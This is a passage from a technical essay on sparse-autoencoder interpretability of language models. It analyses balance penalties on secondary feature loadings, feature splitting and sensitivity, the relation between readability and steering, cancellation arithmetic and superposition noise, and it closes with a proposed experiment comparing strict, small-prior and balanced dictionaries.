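A researcher could instead group features by their directions or by how often they are active together. Let c_A be the average direction of the features in group A, and c_B the average for group B. Setting sᵢ = dᵢ · c_A and nᵢ = dᵢ · c_B gives the same penalty without concept labels. If the features in a group have similar main loadings, balance reduces to c_A · c_B = 0, which means the group centres must be perpendicular even though individual features may overlap.

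This is looser than OrtSAE, which pushes each feature away from its nearest neighbour. It still limits the number of groups, because a space cannot contain more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a dictionary of 65,536 features would have to average at least 28 features per group. The penalty could also separate groups that the network represents with overlapping directions, such as months and holidays.

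Dropping the groups and requiring each feature's overlaps with all the others to sum to zero would achieve little. Random directions in a high-dimensional space have positive and negative overlaps about equally often, so their average is close to zero anyway.

A bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that 65,536 unit directions in 2,304 dimensions must have a root-mean-square cosine of at least .02, so OrtSAE can never reduce the squared overlaps to zero. Positive and negative overlaps can still cancel to give a signed sum of exactly zero, but this makes the signed condition weak, since it permits large overlaps.

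### Concepts spread over several features

Mueller and colleagues measured a features-by-concepts table directly. They generated about 382,000 training sentences and labelled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They measured how important each feature was for predicting each concept, using Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

Most rows of the table were close to the strict form, with a feature predicting only one of the four concepts. The columns were not close to it because each concept depended on many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving. Balance could matter in this situation, but four concepts are too few to show what else the features respond to.

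Other probing results agree that one feature is usually not enough. In Chanin's audit, probes using five features were 13 points more accurate than probes using one. Karvonen and colleagues found that the advantage of autoencoders over principal components grew substantially between one feature and five. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports that the best single feature reached about 82% of the full dictionary's score, but that figure includes the accuracy available by guessing. If the full dictionary were 95% accurate, the single feature would be about 78% accurate. Since guessing gives 50%, the single feature would provide only 28 of the 45 points above chance.

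One reason for the spread is that features miss some of the texts they should be active on. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least .9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges confirmed that the missed texts fitted, rating 79% of them indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for real examples. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts on which a feature is active, was lower in wider dictionaries.

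Feature splitting is another reason. Makelov and colleagues found that autoencoders split what seemed to be one concept into many features, and they reproduced this in toy models. If "science" has separate features for physics, chemistry and biology, a probe that averages over many texts can use all three. A single sentence about chemistry may activate only one of them, and then the other two can't cancel its secondary loadings.

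These scores also need a control, such as the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues, because with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

### Readable features and steering

To steer a model, researchers add a feature's direction to the activation, or raise the feature's strength, and see how the output changes. If more readable features gave better control over the output, that would be a practical reason to prefer the strict form.

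Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 autoencoders on three language models. They measured readability by whether a language model could use a feature's description to predict which texts activate the feature. For steering, another model rated how well the output included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The autoencoders' rankings on the two measures had a Kendall correlation of .30, so the more readable of two autoencoders also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

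The relationship depended on sparsity.

| Approximate L0 | Kendall correlation between readability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | .54 |
| 80 | .35 |
| 160 | .18 |
| 320 | .18 |
| 520 | −.22 |
| 820 | −.05 |

Only the correlation at an L0 of 50 clearly differs from zero. The average across the six levels is .17, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so part of the overall correlation may reflect differences in sparsity.

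Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities when amplified. This improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but among the selected features, the correlation between readability and usefulness for steering fell to about zero. More readable features are somewhat more useful for steering on average, but readability does not help choose among the best ones.

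Better labels may matter more. Jørgensen and Hansen used their tag-based labels to steer Gemma 2 9B almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, although prompting worked better. They succeeded with dictionaries of both low and high L0. They also selected only features with a measurable effect on the output, so the result does not depend on readability alone.

Mueller and colleagues show why a clean table is not enough. They steered with the best feature for each concept and used a probe at the model's last layer to measure the effects on all four concepts. Their selectivity score is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the others. The table gives the averages for training data in which two concepts correlated at only .1.

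| Autoencoder | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | .29 | .25 |
| TopK | .84 | .45 |
| Sparse shift (trained on differences between activations) | .29 | .37 |

A score of .25 means that the unintended effects added up to four times the intended one. The strength of the intervention may explain some of this, since the researchers set each feature to five times its highest normal value. But features that predicted only one concept still changed several, so a penalty that only simplifies the measured table might not make steering more precise.

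### Cancellation with few active features

The main difficulty is that the secondary loadings balance across a whole block, while a sparse code uses only a few of the block's features. Suppose a block has ten features that each load .8 on A, and that five of them load .2 on B and the other five load −.2. If all ten are active at strength 1, they contribute 8 units of A and none of B.

If only k are active and their signs are random, the contributions to A still add up to .8k. Those to B partly cancel and typically reach .2√k in one direction or the other. The contamination relative to the signal is therefore

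.2√k / .8k = .25/√k.

Drawing the features from a balanced block of ten helps slightly more, because each positive loading drawn leaves fewer positive ones behind.

| Active features from the block | All signs the same | Random signs | Random draw from the balanced ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .25 | .25 |
| 2 | .25 | .18 | .17 |
| 5 | .25 | .11 | .08 |
| 10 | .25 | .08 | 0 |

The number k counts only the active features from one block, so it is much smaller than L0. If a token has 50 active features spread evenly over 25 concepts, k is 2 and about 70% of the contamination remains. With random signs, reducing the contamination to a tenth would take 100 active features for a single concept, more than many dictionaries activate per token in total.

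Unequal strengths also weaken the cancellation. If two features have opposite loadings on B but one is three times as active as the other, the contamination is (.6 − .2)/(2.4 + .8) = .125. This is half the value for one feature alone, whereas two equally active features would give zero.

Random signs may be too pessimistic an assumption, because the reconstruction error discourages contamination. On a token that contains A but not B, any B in the reconstruction counts as an error, so training rewards the encoder for activating features whose loadings on B cancel on that token. This cancellation requires more active features. For example, if two unit directions contain only A and B, in the ratio .8 to ±.2, one of them can reconstruct a token containing A at strength 1 with a squared error of .06, and adding the other removes the error. At a fixed L0, activating a feature for some other concept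 instead of the second direction will often reduce the error by more than .06. A single feature pointing exactly along A would need no cancellation, so the sparsity penalty favors the strict solution here.

When a token contains both A and B, the best features for the encoder to select are those with positive loadings on B. Those loadings then provide useful information about B, so forcing them to cancel would make the reconstruction worse.

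### Non-negative codes and later layers

Feature strengths cannot be negative, so a feature with a loading of −.2 on B can only subtract B, and only a second feature active on the same token can cancel a positive loading. The one benefit of this restriction is that the contributions to A never cancel one another.

Training a dictionary does not change the network's own activations, so later layers matter only when someone steers the model or replaces an activation with its reconstruction. Loadings cancel before any later layer acts only if they cancel within a single token. If they cancel only across tokens, so that a ReLU unit's reading of B is .2 on one token and −.2 on another, the unit outputs .2 and 0, which average .1 rather than 0. Setting a threshold of .2 would remove the false reading but also lower every true reading of B by .2.

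Later layers may disrupt this cancellation less than the example suggests. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least .98 in every case. They tested only two concept values this way, but the result suggests that opposite side effects can pass through later layers and still cancel in the output.

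A balanced block is therefore better suited to steering than to reading single tokens, because a researcher who is steering can activate all ten features together in the right proportions, which cancels B completely. A researcher reading a token can't choose which features are active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) presents preliminary evidence that changes in the set of active features do not match human judgments of changes in meaning. A small rewording could therefore change which loadings on B are active and how much contamination they cause.

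### Overlap noise in superposition

The superposition hypothesis also relies on small overlaps that partly cancel. When a later layer reads one feature along its direction, it also picks up a little of every other active feature. Shi and colleagues write the result as

reading = fᵢ + Σ cos θᵢⱼ fⱼ,

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the directions of features i and j, and the sum runs over the other features. With 50 other features active at strength 1 and overlaps of .02, the unwanted part could reach 50 × .02 = 1, as large as the signal. With random signs it would typically be only √50 × .02 = .14. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) derives the same pattern for independent features, with a noise variance that grows in proportion to the number of active features.

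In superposition, activating more features adds noise without adding signal, because the extra features usually represent other concepts. The extra features in a balanced block all add to the signal for A, so the relative contamination falls. Raising L0 would help a balanced block only if the extra features came from that block.

A balance penalty is also unnecessary for unrelated concepts in superposition, because directions in a high-dimensional space already have both positive and negative overlaps. The penalty would have the most effect where the overlaps share a sign, often because the concepts are correlated.

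Correlation also undermines the .25/√k calculation. If features with positive loadings on B tend to be active together, their signs on a given token are not independent. With a correlation of ρ between any two signs, the contamination becomes

.25 × √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k].

For ρ = .2 and k = 5, this is .15 instead of .11. No matter how many features are active, it never falls below .25√ρ, which is also .11 for ρ = .2.

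In some cases the overlaps are part of the signal. Prieto and colleagues show that if correlated data fit exactly into the available dimensions, a linear autoencoder with the best weights satisfies

contribution of the overlaps to feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ,

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, which need not have unit length. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, ‖wᵢ‖² averages .1, so the overlaps supply about 90% of a typical word's reconstruction. Making them cancel would destroy most of it. Real text fits only approximately, but the same mechanism operates in part.

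Whether a network uses overlaps this way depends on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on twelve features with circular correlations, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle and used the overlaps constructively. With six to ten dimensions, they placed features in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference.

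Random overlaps do not cancel the mixing caused by a low L0 either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated their five-concept experiment with small positive and negative overlaps between the concept directions. At an L0 of 1.9, just below the correct value of 2, the features still mixed correlated concepts according to the sign of the correlation, though the pattern was noisier.

### An experiment to decide between the forms

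Beauducel tested balance on questionnaires, and those results provide little evidence about sparse codes. OrtSAE and C2R both use squared cosines, which treat overlaps of .2 and −.2 the same, so their results provide no evidence for or against balance.

A direct test would train four types of dictionary.

| Dictionary | Extra penalty |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None |
| Strict | A very large multiple of Σ nᵢ² |
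| Small-prior | A moderate multiple of Σ nᵢ², like a normal prior centred on zero |
| Balanced | γ Σ I(A, B)² |

All four should have the same number of features, the same L0 and the same training text, with at least five random seeds each. BatchTopK is convenient because it sets L0 directly. A fifth dictionary should use the balance penalty with features assigned to random blocks of the same sizes. If it does as well as the balanced one, the concepts are not responsible for any improvement.

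An easier first step is to calculate I(A, B) in existing public dictionaries. If it is already near zero, the penalty would change little. If most secondary loadings have the same sign, absorption or hedging may be producing them, and the penalty would only hide the error.

The next step should use synthetic activations, because their true loadings are known. Each concept needs several true features so that blocks exist. The secondary loadings should take three forms.

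| True secondary loadings | Dictionary that should do best |
|---|---|
| All zero | Strict |
| Positive and negative, cancelling over each block | Balanced |
| All positive | Unconstrained or small-prior |

The third case is essential because Beauducel's simulation left it out. Researchers should run each case with independent and correlated concepts, and with L0 at and below the correct value. They should measure the error in the recovered loadings and, for each number k of active features from the block, how much B appears in the reconstruction of tokens that contain only A. If that amount falls no faster than .25/√k, the encoder is not selecting combinations that cancel.

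Gemma 2 2B is a sensible source of real activations because many earlier results use it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing dictionaries over L0 values from 20 to 200. Half of the labelled concepts should be used to define the penalty and the other half only for testing, since testing on the same concepts would give the constrained dictionaries an unfair advantage. The supervised dictionaries of Makelov and colleagues could show how well a method with full knowledge of the concepts performs.

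Probing with one, two, five and ten features would show how widely each concept is spread. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses a suite of 113 yes-or-no tasks that would suit this purpose, with a partly frozen dictionary as a control. The RAVEL test in SAEBench measures side effects, which probing cannot, by copying feature strengths from one city's token to another's. For example, the test might try to make the model place Paris in Japan, then check whether the model still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

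The most important comparison is steering, first with the best single feature and then with the whole block. By the calculations above, balance should help little with single features but considerably with blocks. To justify its extra complexity, the balanced dictionary should cause fewer side effects than the small-prior one when researchers steer with whole blocks, including blocks for concepts that were not used in the penalty. If the strict dictionary does equally well at the same L0 and reconstruction error, there is no reason to keep the secondary loadings.
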